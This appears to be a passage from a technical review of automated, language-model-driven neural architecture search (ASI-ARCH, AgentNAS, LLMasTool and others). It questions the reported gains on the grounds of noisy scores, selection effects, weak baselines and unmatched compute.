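The best of the five finalists averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, another human design. Its gain of 0.97 points over DeltaNet is nearly three times Mamba2's 0.34. But it was picked as the best of five using these same scores, and the five gained 0.56 points on average. Their average gain fell from 0.77 points on the eight benchmarks used during the search to 0.29 on six new ones, as would be expected if selection had favoured lucky scores.

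The scores include no measure of the spread between training runs, and a single benchmark can move the average a lot. Gated DeltaNet, a refined version of DeltaNet, averaged 0.58 points less than the original, mostly because it scored 6.6 points lower on one reading test.

The prompt requires the layer width and the number of attention heads to stay the same, but the paper gives no parameter limit. Most candidates had parameter counts in the lower part of the range, so added parameters probably don't explain all of the gains. The finalists still needed 42% to 99% more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18% to 32% more slowly. In the same training time, DeltaNet could have been trained on 21% to 48% more text. A wider DeltaNet with the same training time would be a fairer baseline.

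All candidates used the same training data, batch size and learning rate schedule. Differences in training setup therefore can't explain differences in performance, although the search may have favoured designs that suit this learning rate.

**Selection.** The search scored each candidate by its loss, its benchmark results and a language model's opinion of the design. The small models answered only 500 questions per benchmark. At 37% accuracy, an average over seven such benchmarks has a sampling error of

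$$\sqrt{\frac{0.37 \times 0.63}{500 \times 7}} \approx 0.8 \text{ points},$$

though some of this cancels when all the models answer the same questions. Many of the 105 architectures had beaten Gated DeltaNet by less than that at 20 million parameters. The one with the largest gain at that size (4.09 points) gained only 1.28 at 340 million, while the eventual leader there had gained just 0.43 in the small test.

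Xu, Liu and colleagues reran the search twice with 120 results each, replaced the hand-picked papers with a collection assembled by an AI system, and compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general program for evolving code. The reruns ended with similar scores, and the AI-assembled collection worked about as well as the original. None of these experiments removed the feedback or chose parents at random.

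In the comparison with OpenEvolve, each system had 120 attempts. ASI-ARCH's best loss was 4.104, OpenEvolve's was 4.345, and DeltaNet's loss was 4.386. But 37.4% of ASI-ARCH's attempts produced a usable result and only 8.3% of OpenEvolve's did, so the comparison is between the best of about 45 networks and the best of about 10. If both systems wrote equally good networks, ASI-ARCH would still have the best one 82% of the time. Its higher success rate is an advantage, but it comes partly from checking and debugging the code.

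Independent proposals might reproduce much of the rest. About 76% of all candidates beat DeltaNet at the smallest size, so beating it there is weak evidence for the search. The number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. Xu, Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that discoveries grow with compute, but a model with a constant 6% success rate and no feedback would produce the same line. The average of the 50 best candidates also kept improving, as it would in any growing sample.

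A run of 120 independent proposals, at about 5.6 GPU hours per experiment, would take roughly 700 GPU hours, about the same as each rerun. The run should keep the same model, papers and code checks, and hide only the past results.

### Simple sampling against evolving code

Researchers have run this control for other kinds of programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) uses two baselines. One samples programs independently and keeps the best. The other, the random-parents control, shows the model a random subset of earlier programs that ran, whatever their scores.

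ShinkaEvolve, which keeps an archive of programs and chooses which ones to develop, was compared with two baselines, independent sampling and randomly chosen parent programs. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and random parents did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. On ten optimisation contests with 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

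The result differed on ten machine-learning competitions, where the comparison was with AIDE, a system built for such tasks. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two competitions, while using random parents did so on six. Showing the model earlier programs therefore seems to help on these tasks, even without selecting the best ones.

The setup often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found a known circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, and in one of three runs when it didn't. On another problem, all three methods improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482 after Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the mathematical formulation.

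A larger study found a clear benefit from feedback. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem on 40 optimisation contests:

| Search | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve (reimplemented) | 27 | 1,402 |
| FlashEvolve, which builds on the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |
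| Refinement that always restarts from the problem statement | 54 | 1,560 |

The last method revises a program for six turns using its test results, then starts over. It beat independent proposals by 133 points (*p* = 0.010 after correction for multiple comparisons), even though it tested little more than half as many programs. FlashEvolve beat them by 116 points. So learning from a program's results helped more than making extra attempts, but carrying the best program over to new attempts brought no detectable gain.

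ShinkaEvolve did no better than independent proposals for two reasons. Its archive made each prompt long, so it could test fewer programs with the same number of tokens, and it gained less from each program it tested. Giving both methods the same number of programs instead of tokens would have removed the first disadvantage. Training a neural network usually takes far more compute than writing its code, so matching the number of trained networks is more important than matching tokens.

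These programs run in seconds and their scores are fairly reliable. Feedback from a briefly trained network is noisier, so the 133-point gain may not carry over to architecture search. The gain still makes it plausible that ASI-ARCH would beat independent proposals.

### A search space written by a language model

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* describes AgentNAS, which separates the language model's work from the search. The model first designs a network, using feedback from up to 160 evaluations. It then divides the network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each. An ordinary algorithm uses another 160 evaluations to explore the possible combinations, of which there can be up to 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸). Because the slots and modules form a list, they are easy to recombine at random.

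Random search and regularized evolution each won three of six tasks in this space. The older einspace method uses a hand-written grammar instead, with 1,000 evaluations for both algorithms when neither starts from an existing network. These are the errors in percent on three tasks, which ask for the language of a word, the number of different classes among four small images, and the outcome of a chess game:

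| Task | einspace, random search | einspace, evolution | AgentNAS, random search | AgentNAS, evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 12.99 | 11.88 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| CIFARTile | 69.10 | 69.11 | 11.28 | 8.48 |
| Chesseract | 38.54 | 40.50 | 33.51 | 31.39 |

Changing the algorithm changes the error by at most 2.8 points in either space. Moving random search from one space to the other lowers the error by 12.5, 57.8 and 5.0 points, with less than a sixth as many evaluations. Since random search is the same in both spaces, the lower errors must come from which networks it samples and how those networks train.

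The language model's first design accounts for most of the final performance. Its errors on the three tasks were already 0.85%, 11.20% and 33.84% before any recombination, so random search added little. The second phase's count of 160 evaluations also excludes the 160 used to produce this design.

The experimenters tested the modules separately by building slots around a standard network and comparing the result with einspace starting from the same network. AgentNAS did clearly better on two of the five tasks they could run, CIFARTile (21.99% against 39.35%) and the image task Spherical (53.51% against 66.37%), and slightly worse on the other three.

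The training recipe explains some of the difference, because the language model chose longer training. With einspace's recipe, the final AgentNAS network's error on CIFARTile rose from 8.48% to 17.99%, still far below 69.10%. In another control, the model could change only the recipe of its first design. After 160 evaluations, that network had an error of 57.23% on CIFARTile, compared with 11.20% when the model could also change the architecture. Architecture search also did better on four of the other five tasks.

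However, einspace is a weak baseline. Random sampling there gives an error of 74.75% on CIFARTile, about the same as guessing among four equally common classes. Random search in the hand-designed DARTS space had an error of 9.26%, lower than random search among the language model's modules. On Language, the DARTS space did worse, with an error of 9.88% compared with 0.46% for the language model's modules.

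The three-to-three split doesn't prove evolution is useless. Evolution's largest win was 38.71% against 43.96% on Spherical, but ten repeats of the whole pipeline averaged 45.21% there, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Some of that spread comes from different starting designs, which the two algorithms shared in the direct comparison. Over the ten repeats, evolution significantly improved on the language model's design on three of six tasks, by 1.3 to 2.2 points on average. Ten repeats of random search would show how much of this gain depends on evolution.

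AgentNAS normally limits memory and training time but not parameters, and its CIFAR-100 network had 26.0 million parameters, compared with 4.9 million for a DARTS-based method. When limited to 4.9 million, AgentNAS used 4.1 million and still had a lower error than the DARTS-based method, 18.10% against 24.02%. It also performed better at matched size on the other two tasks tested this way, so its lead on these three tasks doesn't depend on larger networks.

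### Recombining modules that people wrote

Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, collected over 1,400 modules from public code libraries. Their system, LLMasTool, edits a network by swapping, adding or removing modules. It starts from a small phone network with 24.21% accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class set of photographs. Each version below tries 100 architectures and trains them for one epoch:

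| How the system chooses the next network | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Language model rewrites the code | 28.62 |
| Language model picks an edit | 33.44 |
| Same, with past results in the prompt | 33.45 |
| Random direction, language model fills in the details | 36.18 |
| Same, with the option of repeating successful edits | 38.86 |
| Same, favouring kinds of edit that worked before | 40.78 |

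Showing the model past results made no difference, and random directions scored 2.7 points higher than its own ideas. Feedback helped when an algorithm used it. Repeating successful edits added another 2.7 points, and favouring successful kinds of edit added 1.9. These are single figures without a spread, and a simpler version of the last step scored only 33.22%, so the 1.9-point gain needs to be replicated. Limiting the full system to basic modules lowered its score to 33.21%, a larger effect than that of any of these steps.

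In the main experiments, Yoshimura and colleagues capped networks at 1.5 million parameters and 0.2 billion multiply-adds for CIFAR images, the limits of NAS-Bench-201. After 100 architectures, the system averaged 76.52% on CIFAR-100, 3 points above the best network in that benchmark. This is a strong result at matched size, but it reflects the wider choice of modules as well as the search. The random search in the paper's table, which scored 71.04%, samples only the NAS-Bench-201 space.

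*LM-Searcher* (2025) likewise takes its random search result from an earlier paper, which does little harm on a benchmark with stored accuracies.

### Architecture or tuning

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* used its four conditions to separate the effect of architecture from that of tuning on small transformers. Each run had about 100 experiments, with five minutes of training each. On English text, the default network scored 1.153 bits per byte (lower is better), the tuning-only agent's network scored 1.147, and the unrestricted agent's network scored 1.123, so architecture accounts for 81% of the unrestricted agent's gain.

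That doesn't show that the agent was needed to find it. The agent's lead over random architecture search on English text was not significant (*p* = 0.63). With five agent runs and three random ones, the test would reliably detect only differences of more than two standard deviations, and the observed difference was 1.35.

On text descriptions of molecules, the agent beat random search (*p* = 0.044), but the tuning-only agent beat the unrestricted one. The random networks kept the default training settings, so the agent's lead over them may have come from tuning. Equal training time puts slow networks at a disadvantage, but the paper states no parameter cap.

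Other studies also find that language models add more by expanding the search space than by searching a fixed one. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), conventional methods beat language-model agents at tuning a fixed list of settings, given 24 hours each. An agent that could edit the code came closer, but the conventional methods reached a similar result about four times as fast. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), each method had 50 trials. Conventional search matched or beat a code-editing agent on three of four datasets, and did better on all four when it could also choose among modules the agent had written. The code-editing agent had only one run per dataset.

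On every benchmark in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent free to change the network and the loss also did much better than one restricted to tuning. Both agents had the same model, hardware and 12 hours. This is good evidence that the gains don't come from tuning alone, but the experiment doesn't compare feedback with independent proposals.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) applies teams of agents to ASI-ARCH's problem. *AutoBCI* (2026) reports networks for reading brain signals, designed by language models over six rounds. With Claude Opus, the best validation accuracy rose by 3 points to 66.3%, and the median of each round's candidates rose from 61.6% to 65.5%. The median is more informative because extra attempts raise the best score but not the median. With Claude Sonnet, the best score improved while the median only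 fluctuated, a pattern that independent proposals would also produce.
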